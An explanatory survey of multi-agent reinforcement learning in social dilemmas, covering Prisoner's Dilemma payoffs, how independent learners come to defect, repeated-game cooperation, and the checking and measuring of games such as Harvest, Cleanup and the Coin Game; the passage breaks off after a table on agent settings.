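# Multi-agent reinforcement learning in social dilemmas: how defection emerges and how mixed populations behave

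## Social dilemmas and the agents that learn to play them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several computer programs, called agents, in a shared environment, where each learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. The agents' interests may align, conflict, or do some of each. When interests are mixed, the agents can learn behavior that leaves all of them worse off than they would be under another outcome they could have reached together. Games with this property are called social dilemmas.

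A shared orchard is the usual example. Several agents move about a grid, and each earns a point for every apple it picks. Apples grow back only where other apples hang nearby. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which describes a suite of test games, an empty spot regrows its apple with probability 0.025 per time step if at least three apples are nearby, 0.005 if there are two, and 0.001 if there is one. With none nearby the probability is zero, so a patch that has been picked clean stays empty for the rest of the game. An agent alone in the orchard has no reason to eat the last apple in a patch, except near the end of the game. An agent with rivals does have a reason, because another agent may take any apple it leaves. *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models* (2023) notes that self-interested harvesters tend to over-harvest because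 they capture only part of the benefit of regrowth.

Researchers still use the orchard. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) has seven agents sharing six patches, and *OpenSocialJax* (2026) uses five language-model agents, each instructed that only its own points count.

Such games raise two questions. How do agents that pursue only their own reward come to exploit one another without being told to? What happens when conservative agents, which spare the last apple, train or play alongside defecting agents, which take it?

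### Payoffs, greed and fear

A social dilemma can arise even in a game with two players who each move once. Each player either cooperates or defects, which in the orchard roughly means sparing the last apple or eating it. Each player then receives one of four payoffs. Both receive R, the reward, if they both cooperate, and P, the punishment, if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the "sucker's" payoff.

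Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a game as a social dilemma when its payoffs meet these conditions:

- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an arrangement in which the players take turns exploiting each other.
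- T > R, or P > S, or both: a player has some reason to defect.

The same conditions apply to sequential social dilemmas, where cooperation and defection are courses of behaviour rather than single moves. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) uses these conditions and applies them to each player separately when the players' payoffs differ.

The two reasons to defect are called greed and fear. Greed is T − R, the extra a player gets by defecting against a cooperator. Fear is P − S, the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses both words only for these payoff differences, not for emotions, and a program with a single adjustable number can respond to either one. Three classic games differ in which of the two is present.

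| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In Chicken a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, but two defectors get the worst outcome of all, so the best reply to a defector is to give way. In Stag Hunt nobody can beat mutual cooperation. A player defects there only out of doubt about the other. The Prisoner's Dilemma combines both motives, and its payoffs in the table serve as the running example. Laid out as a matrix, with the row player's payoff first in each cell, they are:

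| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, a player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Against a defector, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better whatever the co-player does, but two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

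### How the agents learn

Learning agents do not go through that reasoning. They start with more or less random behaviour and change it according to what it earns.

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes, usually a neural network. After each time step the environment returns a reward, a single number such as 1 for an apple and 0 for a step without one. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), an early version of the orchard for learning agents, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the orchard resets and even the stripped patches return. The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of its rewards,

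r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Leibo and colleagues used 0.99 by default. At that value a point 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of a point now, so even a fairly patient agent gives slow regrowth little weight.

The general form of such an environment is a Markov game. It has a set of states (where every agent and apple is), a set of actions for each agent, and two rules that apply at every step when n agents act at once in state s:

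next state s′ with probability Pr(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ); reward to agent i of rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ)

In a Markov game, each agent's reward and the next state depend on the actions of all the agents. Often each agent sees only part of the state, such as the squares around it. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest case, with one state and one step.

Two families of learning method recur in the experiments. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that follows when it takes action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate a little towards what it has just experienced:

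Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward just received, the maximum is the estimated value of the best action in the next state, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring. In large games, a neural network replaces the table of estimates.

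Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and V(θ) for the discounted reward it can expect, each update is

θ ← θ + η ∇V(θ)

where ∇V(θ), the gradient, is the direction of change in θ that raises V fastest, and η is the step size. An agent that does not know the rules of the game has to estimate the gradient from play. In effect it makes an action more probable the more reward has followed it.

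Both methods were designed for a single agent in a fixed environment. The simplest way to use them with several agents is independent learning, in which each agent runs its own copy of the method, maximises its own reward, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a form of bounded rationality because no agent reasons about what the others are learning.

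But the co-players are learning too, which makes the environment non-stationary. The same action in the same state can earn a high reward at one point in training and a low one later, even though the rules haven't changed. The guarantee that Q-learning finds the right values applies to a single agent in a stationary environment. With several agents, every improvement in one agent's policy changes what the others experience (Du, Leibo and colleagues, *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, 2023). *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) reports this effect in a simulated orchard. Selfish agents did well near the start of training, when they were still clumsy. As they became more efficient pickers, they exhausted the apples earlier in each episode, and the group's total reward fell. According to *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*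 (2026), independent learning still often ends in overly greedy behaviour and mutual defection unless someone modifies the rewards.

### The selfish gradient in a single round

A short calculation shows that agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma would be drawn towards defection even if their co-player never changed. Non-stationarity makes learning unstable, but it does not drive agents to defect.

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p and its co-player with probability q. Multiplying each payoff by the chance of its cell gives the agent's expected payoff:

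V = 3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 4(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 3q

By symmetry, the co-player's expected payoff is 1 − q + 3p. So when an agent raises its own probability of cooperating, p, its payoff changes at rate −1 and its co-player's at rate +3. Their combined payoff rises at rate 2, but an independent learner follows only the gradient of its own payoff, which is negative. This gradient does not depend on q, so it favours defection however often the co-player cooperates.

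That the rate is exactly constant is a feature of these payoffs. For any payoffs, the agent's own rate of change is

−(q × greed + (1 − q) × fear)

and here greed and fear both equal 1, so the mixture is 1 for every q. *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) calls the property "equal gains from switching"; it amounts to R + P = T + S. In a Prisoner's Dilemma without it the rate varies with q but stays negative, because greed and fear are both positive.

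In the other two games, the direction of learning depends on how often the co-player cooperates. With the Chicken payoffs above, the rate is 1 − 2q, so a learner moves towards cooperation as long as its co-player cooperates less than half the time. In Stag Hunt, the rate is 2q − 1, so the learner moves towards cooperation when its co-player cooperates more than half the time and towards defection when it cooperates less. The starting point in Stag Hunt can therefore determine whether the pair ends up cooperating or defecting.

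In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) trained pairs of very simple learners, each with one adjustable number that set its probability of cooperating. Both agents started at 0.25 and played 4,000 episodes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the running payoffs, the final probability of mutual cooperation was 0.004 per cent, and the pair's joint payoff was 2.02 out of a possible 6. The probability was also 0.004 per cent in their Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium but the agents started below the 0.5 needed to reach it. In Chicken it was 3.7 per cent, with a joint payoff of 5.44. A defector and a cooperator would have earned 5.5 between them, so apparently one agent had learned to defect and the other to cooperate.

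These agents had no memory, and neither could affect how the other treated it later. Experiments from 2026 that did end in cooperation used repeated games, in which agents can respond to earlier moves.

### Repetition makes cooperation possible, but not certain

In the repeated game, the same two players meet repeatedly and can base each move on what happened before. The discount factor can also represent the probability that there will be another round. A strategy is a rule for choosing moves throughout the game. Always-defect defects in every round, whatever the co-player does, while tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move.

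Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates earns 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − γ) in total. An agent that always defects earns 4 once and then 1 for ever, since tit-for-tat answers every defection with another:

4 + γ + γ² + … = 4 + γ/(1 − γ)

Cooperation earns more when 3 > 4(1 − γ) + γ, which simplifies to γ > 1/3. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 4/(1 − γ²), which is also less than 3/(1 − γ) when γ > 1/3.

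A more general version of the sum explains where the third comes from. Let k be the amount by which a co-player is more likely to cooperate after a cooperation than after a defection. For tit-for-tat k is 1, and for always-defect or always-cooperate it is 0. If the co-player responds only to the last move, one extra cooperation costs the agent 1 now and brings back 3k in the next round, discounted by γ. It is worth

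3γk − 1

which is positive only when γk exceeds 1/3. A co-player's responsiveness and an agent's patience can partly make up for each other, but if either is zero the selfish gradient is again −1. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derive the same threshold for players who do not discount: cooperating pays only if the co-player's "degree of reciprocity" is greater than the cost of cooperation divided by the benefit, here 1/3.

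A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the single-round game, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In the repeated game, always-defect against always-defect is still an equilibrium, but when γ is above 1/3, so is tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat, which gives each player three times the payoff. The repeated game also has many other equilibria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) cites a "folk theorem" that, for any fraction of the rounds, there is an equilibrium in which the players both cooperate in that fraction. Cooperation is therefore possible in equilibrium but not guaranteed, and which equilibrium a pair of learners reaches depends on how they learn and where they start.

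Independent learners start in conditions that are unfavourable to cooperation. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) gave randomly initialised agents exact gradients in the repeated game, where they could condition each move on the previous round. The agents still learned to defect with high probability. The expression above suggests why. A random policy is as likely to punish cooperation as to reward it, so k is around zero on average and cooperating appears only to reduce the learner's payoff. The co-player has stopped cooperating by the time the learner might have discovered reciprocity.

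Work from 2026 shows that mutual defection is common but not inevitable. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 selfish gradient learners in a game where cooperation cost half of what it gave. Each learner adjusted its probability of cooperating after a cooperation and after a defection. When all had the same learning rate, the population ended in always-defect. When learning rates varied widely, it ended near generous tit-for-tat, which almost always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Forgiveness collapsed first in both cases, but in the varied population some slow learners that began with a strong tendency to return cooperation still had it after the collapse, which made cooperation profitable for the rest. Small random noise in the updates could also lead a population with equal learning rates to cooperate, though two noisy learners playing only each other still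 ended in mutual defection.

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied pairs of Q-learners that remember one round and never stop exploring. Because these learners keep moving between strategies, the useful measure is how much time they spend in each. Always-defect can be an equilibrium when both learners use it, and so can two cooperative strategies. One cooperates only after a round in which both cooperated. The other, win-stay lose-shift, cooperates whenever both made the same move in the last round. For some payoffs and learning settings, the pair spent more time on cooperative strategies than on defection. Which strategies prevailed depended largely on their stability. A strategy is more stable when the gap between the estimated values of the two actions is larger, because it is then harder for a run of chance results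 to reverse their order.

Tit-for-tat is missing from that list, and the reason matters to any attempt to protect cooperation by making it conditional. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection and sets off a chain of retaliation. The second player would do better to keep cooperating, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. More generally, when 3γk − 1 is positive, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate in every round. A learner surrounded by reciprocators therefore has no incentive to remain one, and may drift into unconditional cooperation.

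### Conservative agents, with and without conditions

A conservative agent forgoes an immediate gain to preserve a shared resource or mutual cooperation. Researchers usually call such an agent "cooperative", "sustainable" or "prosocial". In the orchard, conservative behaviour means specifically not eating the last apple in a patch. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) calls these "endangered apples". A group that never eats them can keep harvesting indefinitely, but the benefit comes only after a period of regrowth, and only if every agent abstains.

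Cooperators differ in how they respond to defection. An unconditional cooperator cooperates whatever its co-player does, while a conditional one cooperates only with those who do the same. With the running example's payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, two cooperators earn 30 each. Against an unconditional cooperator, a permanent defector earns 40 and the cooperator earns nothing. This is exploitation in the strict sense, since the defector earns more than it would from mutual cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, the same defector earns 13 and tit-for-tat earns 9, one point less than it would have earned by defecting from the start. A learner therefore finds that defection earns more against the unconditional cooperator, but it can find that cooperation earns more against tit-for-tat if it explores enough to discover that tit-for-tat reciprocates.

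Conditional strategies can be unfair, as with extortion, which makes cooperation the co-player's best reply while the extortioner keeps the larger share of the gains. They are also hard to apply outside a matrix game. An agent in the orchard sees only part of the grid and has to infer from a bare patch who stripped it. If it retaliates by eating the last apple in the next patch, every agent that feeds there loses, including those that had held back.

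## Building a game and checking that it is a social dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the designer labels one move "cooperate" and the other "defect" and picks payoffs that meet the conditions. The orchard has no such labels, because an agent there can step, turn and sometimes fire a beam, and a step towards an apple may be part of a careful harvest or a greedy one. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, describe cooperation and defection in such games as sequences of choices. An agent can also cooperate partly, for example by sparing the last apple in most patches but not in all of them. Whether a spatial game is a social dilemma therefore depends on what whole policies earn against one another, and researchers usually have to run the game to find out.

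### The definition of a sequential social dilemma

Leibo and colleagues gave the standard definition in 2017. A sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game and two sets of policies, one cooperating and one defecting, with no policy in both. Take a policy C from the first set and a policy D from the second, and let V(X, Y) be the discounted reward a player can expect when it follows X and its co-player follows Y. The four payoffs are then

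R = V(C, C), S = V(C, D), T = V(D, C), P = V(D, D)

The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some starting states, these payoffs meet the same conditions as in a matrix game.

Leibo and colleagues proposed sorting policies into the two sets by a measure of behaviour, α, with two thresholds. A policy cooperates if its α is below the lower threshold and defects if its α is above the upper one. Policies in the gap belong to neither set. In a game where players can knock each other out with a beam, α is the number of shots divided by the time both players were in the game. Without that division, an agent that had just removed its rival would appear cooperative only because it had nobody left to shoot.

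Lerer and Peysakhovich use a definition without thresholds. Cooperative policies are those that maximise the two players' combined reward, and a game is a social dilemma if no pair of cooperative policies is an equilibrium. This excludes Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Stag Hunt does count as a social dilemma under the 2017 definition, because fear alone is enough.

### Five standard games

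Gathering has two players and a small supply of apples. An apple is worth 1 point and reappears a fixed number of steps after a player picks it. Each player can fire a beam in the direction it faces, and two hits remove the other player for a set time. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to shoot is to have the apples to oneself for a while. The designer can adjust how quickly apples return and how long a removed player stays out.

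In Wolfpack, two players act as wolves hunting a moving prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Cooperating means hunting together and defecting means hunting alone. Leibo and colleagues measure defection as two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture, which is 0 for a pair that always hunts together and 1 for a pair that never does.

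Harvest, also called the commons game, is the orchard game, though versions differ in their details. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), an empty spot with three or more apples nearby regrows its apple with probability 0.05 per step, twice the rate in the version described earlier.

Cleanup requires work, whereas Harvest requires restraint. Waste keeps appearing in a river, and as it builds up, apples in a field elsewhere on the map grow more slowly and eventually stop growing. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, growth stops when waste covers 40 per cent of the river, and each episode begins with the river too dirty for apples to grow, so somebody has to clean before anyone can score. Cleaning earns no reward, and the agent that does it is away from the apples while the others eat. Economists call this a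 public goods problem, because an agent gives up reward to provide something everyone shares. Harvest is a commons problem, in which each agent is tempted to use up something everyone shares.

The Coin Game, or Coins, comes from Lerer and Peysakhovich. A red player and a blue player move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. A cooperating player collects only coins of its own colour.

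A rough calculation shows that this game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that coins appear one at a time, that both colours are equally likely, and that when both players chase a coin, each gets it half the time. Two cooperators then earn 0.5 each per coin. Two defectors also pick up half the coins each, but each loses 2 points on a quarter of all coins, so both earn 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 0.75 and the cooperator loses 0.25. The payoffs are therefore T = 0.75, R = 0.5, P = 0 and S = −0.25, and greed and fear are both 0.25.

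Researchers have changed the rules of the Coin Game so often that scores from different papers are rarely comparable. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, use a 5 × 5 grid, one coin at a time and episodes of 100 steps. If both players reach a coin together, one of them gets it at random. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* has episodes of 500 steps in which coins appear at random on empty squares, so two perfect cooperators can expect about 50 points between them. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) uses a 3 × 3 grid with edges that wrap around, one coin of each colour at all times and episodes of 16 steps. If both players reach a coin together in this version, both score.

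The beam also differs between versions. In the 2017 version of Harvest, from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, one hit removes an agent for 25 steps and changes nobody's score directly. Hughes and colleagues replaced removal with a fine, which costs the shooter 1 point and the target 50. *Fairness over Equality* went back to removal in 2026. Removing an agent leaves more apples for the rest, while a fine only lowers scores. In a game with fines, a group can keep its apples growing and still have a poor total score, so Hughes and colleagues reported the number of apples eaten as well as the points.

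### Checking a game with two players

Leibo and colleagues checked Gathering as follows:

1. They trained pairs of agents in many versions of the game, for 40 million steps each. The versions ranged from plentiful apples and short removals, which favour restraint, to scarce apples and long removals, which favour aggression.
2. They took the policies from the mild versions as cooperators and those from the harsh versions as defectors.
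3. They drew a cooperating and a defecting policy for each player and played them against each other for an episode.
4. They entered the rewards in the matching cells of a two-by-two table and repeated the draw until the averages settled. The result is called an empirical payoff matrix.
5. They tested whether R, S, T and P in that matrix met the conditions.

Each combination of apple supply and removal time had its own payoff matrix. Most versions of Gathering that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed is a motive to defect because an agent that removes its rival can take all the apples. Fear is also a motive because a peaceful player facing an aggressive one earns less than it would by fighting back. Two aggressive players take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never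 gets.

Wolfpack produced all three of the classic games, depending on the capture distance and the bonus for hunting together. In both Gathering and Wolfpack, some settings did not meet the conditions for a social dilemma. A game's name is therefore not enough to show that it is a social dilemma, and the game needs to be checked again whenever its settings change.

### Checking a game with many players

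An empirical payoff matrix becomes unwieldy as players are added. With two policies, two players have four combinations and five players have 32. But if the players are interchangeable, a player's payoff depends only on its own choice and on how many of the others cooperate, so two curves can replace the matrix. Let C(k) be the payoff to a player that cooperates when k of the others do, and D(k) the payoff to one that defects. A graph of both against k is called a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

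Hughes and colleagues used these curves to extend the definition to N players. In the notation used here, their conditions are:

- C(N − 1) > D(0): everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect.
- C(N − 1) > C(0): cooperating with cooperators beats cooperating alone.
- D(k) > C(k) when k is small (fear), or when k is large (greed), or both.

When N = 2, C(1) = R, C(0) = S, D(1) = T and D(0) = P, so these conditions are the same as the earlier ones, except that 2R > T + S is not required.

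A five-player public goods game makes a simple example. Each player can contribute or not. A contribution costs the contributor 1 and returns 0.6 to every player, including the contributor. If k others contribute, then

C(k) = 0.6(k + 1) − 1 = 0.6k − 0.4 and D(k) = 0.6k

| Others who contribute (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute, C(k) | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
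| Do not contribute, D(k) | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

A player gains 0.4 by defecting instead of contributing, whatever the others do. Yet each player earns 2 if all five contribute and 0 if nobody does. If one player stops contributing when all five had been, it earns 2.4 and the other four drop to 1.4. Both greed and fear are present, so this is a five-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

The game would still be a social dilemma with any return between 0.2 and 1 in place of 0.6. If a contribution returned more than 1 to each player, players would gain by contributing and there would be no dilemma. If it returned less than 0.2, the five players together would get back less than the contributor gave up, and nobody would have a reason to want the contribution.

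A Schelling diagram also shows where the equilibria are. The number of cooperators tends to fall where the defecting curve is higher, because a cooperator gains by switching, and to rise where the cooperating curve is higher. In the example the defecting curve is higher throughout, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. The 2017 study of the commons game drew such a diagram for agents that used the beam and agents that did not. Late in training, beam users earned more at every point, so the equilibrium was for everyone to use the beam. The group's average return was highest when seven players did not use it. This suggests that the group's best outcome can lie somewhere in the middle of the diagram. The conditions for N players allow this because they have no counterpart to 2R > T + S.

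Nobody can calculate the curves for a grid game from its rules, so Hughes and colleagues (2018) obtained them by forcing agents to cooperate or defect. In Harvest, they changed the environment so that some agents could not pick apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean, so those agents could only free-ride, and gave the others a small group reward to encourage them to clean. They then compared the average returns of the two kinds of agent in groups with different numbers of each. With five players, both games met the conditions for a social dilemma.

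Kong and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2024 with smaller versions. In their Cleanup, with four players on an 8 × 8 grid, there was greed, because a player did better by not cleaning when the other three cooperated. Their Coin Game had both greed and fear, which agrees with the calculation above.

### Measuring what a group achieves

The check establishes that a game contains a conflict of interest. To follow what a group then does in the game, researchers use four measures from the 2017 study of the commons game. Suppose that N agents play for H steps and that agent i collects a total reward of Gᵢ. Averaged over episodes, the measures are:

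- efficiency = Σᵢ Gᵢ / H
- equality = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Gᵢ)
- sustainability = Σᵢ tᵢ / N, where tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i receives a positive reward
- peace = N − (total steps that agents spend removed from the game) / H

Efficiency is the group's total reward per step. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 when all agents earn the same and 1/N when one of N agents earns everything (0.2 for five agents). Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect rewards. In a 1,000-step episode, it is about 500 if the group picks apples steadily throughout, and about 100 if the group picks steadily but strips the orchard by step 200. Peace is the average number of agents in play per step, so it equals the total number of agents if nobody is ever hit. In a 1,000-step episode, each hit that removes an agent for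 25 steps lowers peace by 0.025.

Some of these measures don't work in every game. If the beam only fines players, nobody leaves the game, so the peace measure never changes. For Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues measured how much waste each group removed. The equality formula divides by the group's total reward, so it breaks down when that total is zero or negative, which can happen in the Coin Game or any game with heavy fines.

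Equality can also be high because everyone is doing badly. In the Cleanup experiments by Kong and colleagues in 2024, ordinary selfish learners scored 0.82 for equality, while agents trained to share their rewards scored 0.80. In a larger version of the game, the selfish group earned a total of 0.135 points and the sharing group earned 56.5.

### SocialJax

Checking a many-player game takes a lot of computing because researchers must train both cooperative and defecting policies before comparing them. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rewrote nine games so that thousands of copies can run at once on a graphics processor. The games include Coins, Cleanup and three layouts of Harvest, and most of the nine are adapted from the Melting Pot test suite.

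The speed-up comes entirely from running copies in parallel. A single copy of Coins is slower than the original, at about 2,000 steps per second against 12,000, but 4,096 copies together reach 3.4 million. Training on Coins for a billion steps took under 3 hours, compared with about 150 or 1,300 hours for Melting Pot on the same machine, depending on the training library. At that rate, the 40 million steps that Leibo and colleagues used for each setting would take about seven minutes. The speed-up for Cleanup was 50- to 140-fold.

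Guo and colleagues also published a Schelling diagram for each of the nine games, using a method close to that of Lerer and Peysakhovich. They took cooperators from groups in which all agents received a common reward, and defectors from groups in which each agent received only its own. They mixed the two and averaged the rewards over 30 episodes. The diagram for Cleanup showed greed. Apples grew only if at least three agents cleaned, but once enough agents did, another agent earned more by not helping.

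Fear was a motive to defect in all three layouts of Harvest. In the open layout, a single defector severely cut everyone else's returns. It took the last apple in one patch after another, while the cooperators, which had learned to leave apples on the trees, held back even more. In a layout with two separate rooms, the same damage took more than one defector, because a defector that had emptied one room had to find its way into the other.

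### How the check can mislead

The definition by Leibo and colleagues leaves researchers to set the thresholds for what counts as defection. When Leibo and colleagues built their own matrices, they sorted policies by the conditions of training. Researchers also have to choose what to measure. The rate of beam use works in Gathering, but in Harvest, firing at an agent that is stripping a patch may protect the orchard. *Fairness over Equality* therefore counts two behaviours as defection: firing at an agent that has not defected, and taking the last apples.

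The result of the check can depend on when in training the researcher takes the policies. In the 2017 commons game, after 500 episodes, each additional agent that stopped shooting lowered the returns of everyone else. After 3,000 episodes under the same rules, once more than five agents had stopped shooting, each additional one raised the returns of those that still shot and lowered the returns of those that did not.

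A difference in skill can be mistaken for a difference in intent. The 2017 study also includes Schelling diagrams for fast and slow agents, and for agents with large and small neural networks. Any division of the agents into two groups yields two curves, so the curves alone are not enough to establish that one group is cooperating. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) describes how a player of the Coin Game can be selfish or prosocial and, separately, efficient or inefficient. An inefficient defector takes few of its co-player's coins, so it may be mistaken for a cooperator.

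Guo and colleagues measure cooperation in Coins by counting how many coins of its own colour each agent collects, but this number also rises with skill. By this count, selfish agents (about 101 coins) appeared far more cooperative than agents trained with value decomposition to maximise the team's total (about 15), although the team-trained agents earned more. *Fairness over Equality* uses the proportion of an agent's coins that are its own colour, which depends much less on how fast the agent collects them.

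Their measure for Harvest, the number of apples left on the map, has a different flaw, because an agent that never picks an apple would score very well on it. In the open layout, agents rewarded for leaving the gains to others left about 38 apples, compared with about 24 for agents with a common reward. But the agents that left more apples earned 255 points, while those with a common reward earned 420.

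Differences in skill may also have distorted a Schelling diagram. In the diagram for Coins, Guo and colleagues found fear but no greed, since an agent paired with a cooperator did better by cooperating. This is surprising because an agent can always collect its own coins just as a cooperator would and also pick up any of its co-player's coins in its path, each of which adds a point to its score. Unless the cooperator changes its behaviour in response, this strategy must score at least as well as cooperating. The most likely explanation is that the defecting policies were less skilled at collecting coins.

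The cooperators can also be the weaker group. In Cleanup, groups with a common reward earned 970 points, but groups whose members kept a larger part of their own reward earned 1,780. Guo and colleagues suggest that when everyone shares a single reward, an agent has trouble telling which of its actions helped. A diagram built from common-reward cooperators would then understate what cooperation can achieve.

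Neither kind of diagram shows how hard a policy is to learn. Gathering and Wolfpack can both produce the same Prisoner's Dilemma matrix, but they differ in which policy takes more skill. In Gathering it is defecting, because the agent has to aim at a moving rival, while in Wolfpack it is cooperating, because the wolves have to coordinate.

All of these checks are harder to interpret when the players have unequal opportunities. *Fairness over Equality* calls a sequential social dilemma asymmetric if any of the four payoffs differs between players. In one example, two prisoners face the usual dilemma, but one has an earlier conviction that adds five years to every sentence that prisoner could receive. If that prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 years and the cooperator gets 3, so the defector looks like the victim if we compare only the sentences. The paper corrects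 for this by rescaling each player's payoffs so that the player's own worst outcome is 0 and best outcome is 1. The defector then gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0.

The same paper builds unequal versions of the standard games. In one version of Harvest, five agents earn 0.5 points per apple and five earn 1.5. If all ten behave identically and pick 100 apples each, five finish with 50 points and five with 150. The equality formula then gives 0.75, even though no agent has taken advantage of another. Each type also needs its own pair of Schelling curves, because a single pair would average over the two types and could hide a temptation that only one of them faces.

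## Training self-interested agents and finding out when they defect

The payoff check shows that defecting would earn an agent more reward, but the agent still has to learn how. In Gathering, it has to hit a moving rival twice with a beam, for no immediate reward. Whether agents learn this depends on the settings of the game and the learning method, and on how long they train.

### How a learner discovers exploitation

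An agent in Gathering has eight actions: stepping in four directions, turning left or right, standing still and firing. At the start of training it picks among them at random, so it fires on about one step in eight, or 125 times in an episode of 1,000 steps. Most shots miss, but occasionally two of them hit the rival, which then leaves the game for a while. Q-learning turns this accident into a habit in four stages:

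1. While the rival is away, the agent collects more apples than usual, and its value estimates for those states rise.
2. The second hit leads straight into such a state. The hit itself earns 0, but the update adds the discounted value of the next state, so the estimate for firing from that position rises too.
3. The first hit gains value in the same way, and so does turning to face the rival, because each leads to a state whose value has already risen.
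4. Once firing has the highest estimate in that position, the agent fires whenever it gets there. This produces more removals and more experience to learn from.

A rough calculation gives the conditions under which the habit forms. Suppose two players share the apples equally and each collects h per step. Aiming and firing takes c steps, during which the agent collects nothing, and the rival then stays out for N steps, during which the agent collects 2h. Compared with peaceful harvesting, the discounted gain is

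h × [γᶜ(1 − γᴺ) − (1 − γᶜ)] / (1 − γ)

With c = 10 and N = 25, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 gains 10.5h, while an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 loses 3.3h. After ten steps of aiming, the second agent would lose however long its rival was removed. If apples regrow faster than one player can collect them, removing the rival doesn't increase the agent's harvest, so the attack is a loss at any discount factor.

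### Scarcity and group rewards in the 2017 experiments

Leibo and colleagues tested these effects in 2017 with pairs of independent learners. Each agent had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action from what the agent sees. In this study, the agent saw a window of 16 by 21 squares. The network had two hidden layers of 32 units each. The probability of a random action fell steadily from 1 to 0.1 during training. Training in Gathering lasted 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each.

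Agents became highly aggressive when apples returned slowly or when a removed player stayed out for a long time. They fired much less when apples were plentiful or removals were short. Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the "conflict cost" because the victim loses that time, but it is also how long the shooter has the apples to itself. Differences between the versions of the game appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When an agent's rate of fire changed later, it almost always went up.

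In Wolfpack, wolves hunted together more often when the joint-capture bonus or the capture distance was larger. Some pairs met first and then went after the prey together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before capturing it.

### Patience, memory and network size

Leibo and colleagues then kept the games the same and changed the agents. They tested two values each for the discount factor, the size of the memory an agent learns from, and the size of its network.

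| Setting increased | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | rises | rises |
| Memory size | falls | falls |
| Network size | rises | falls |

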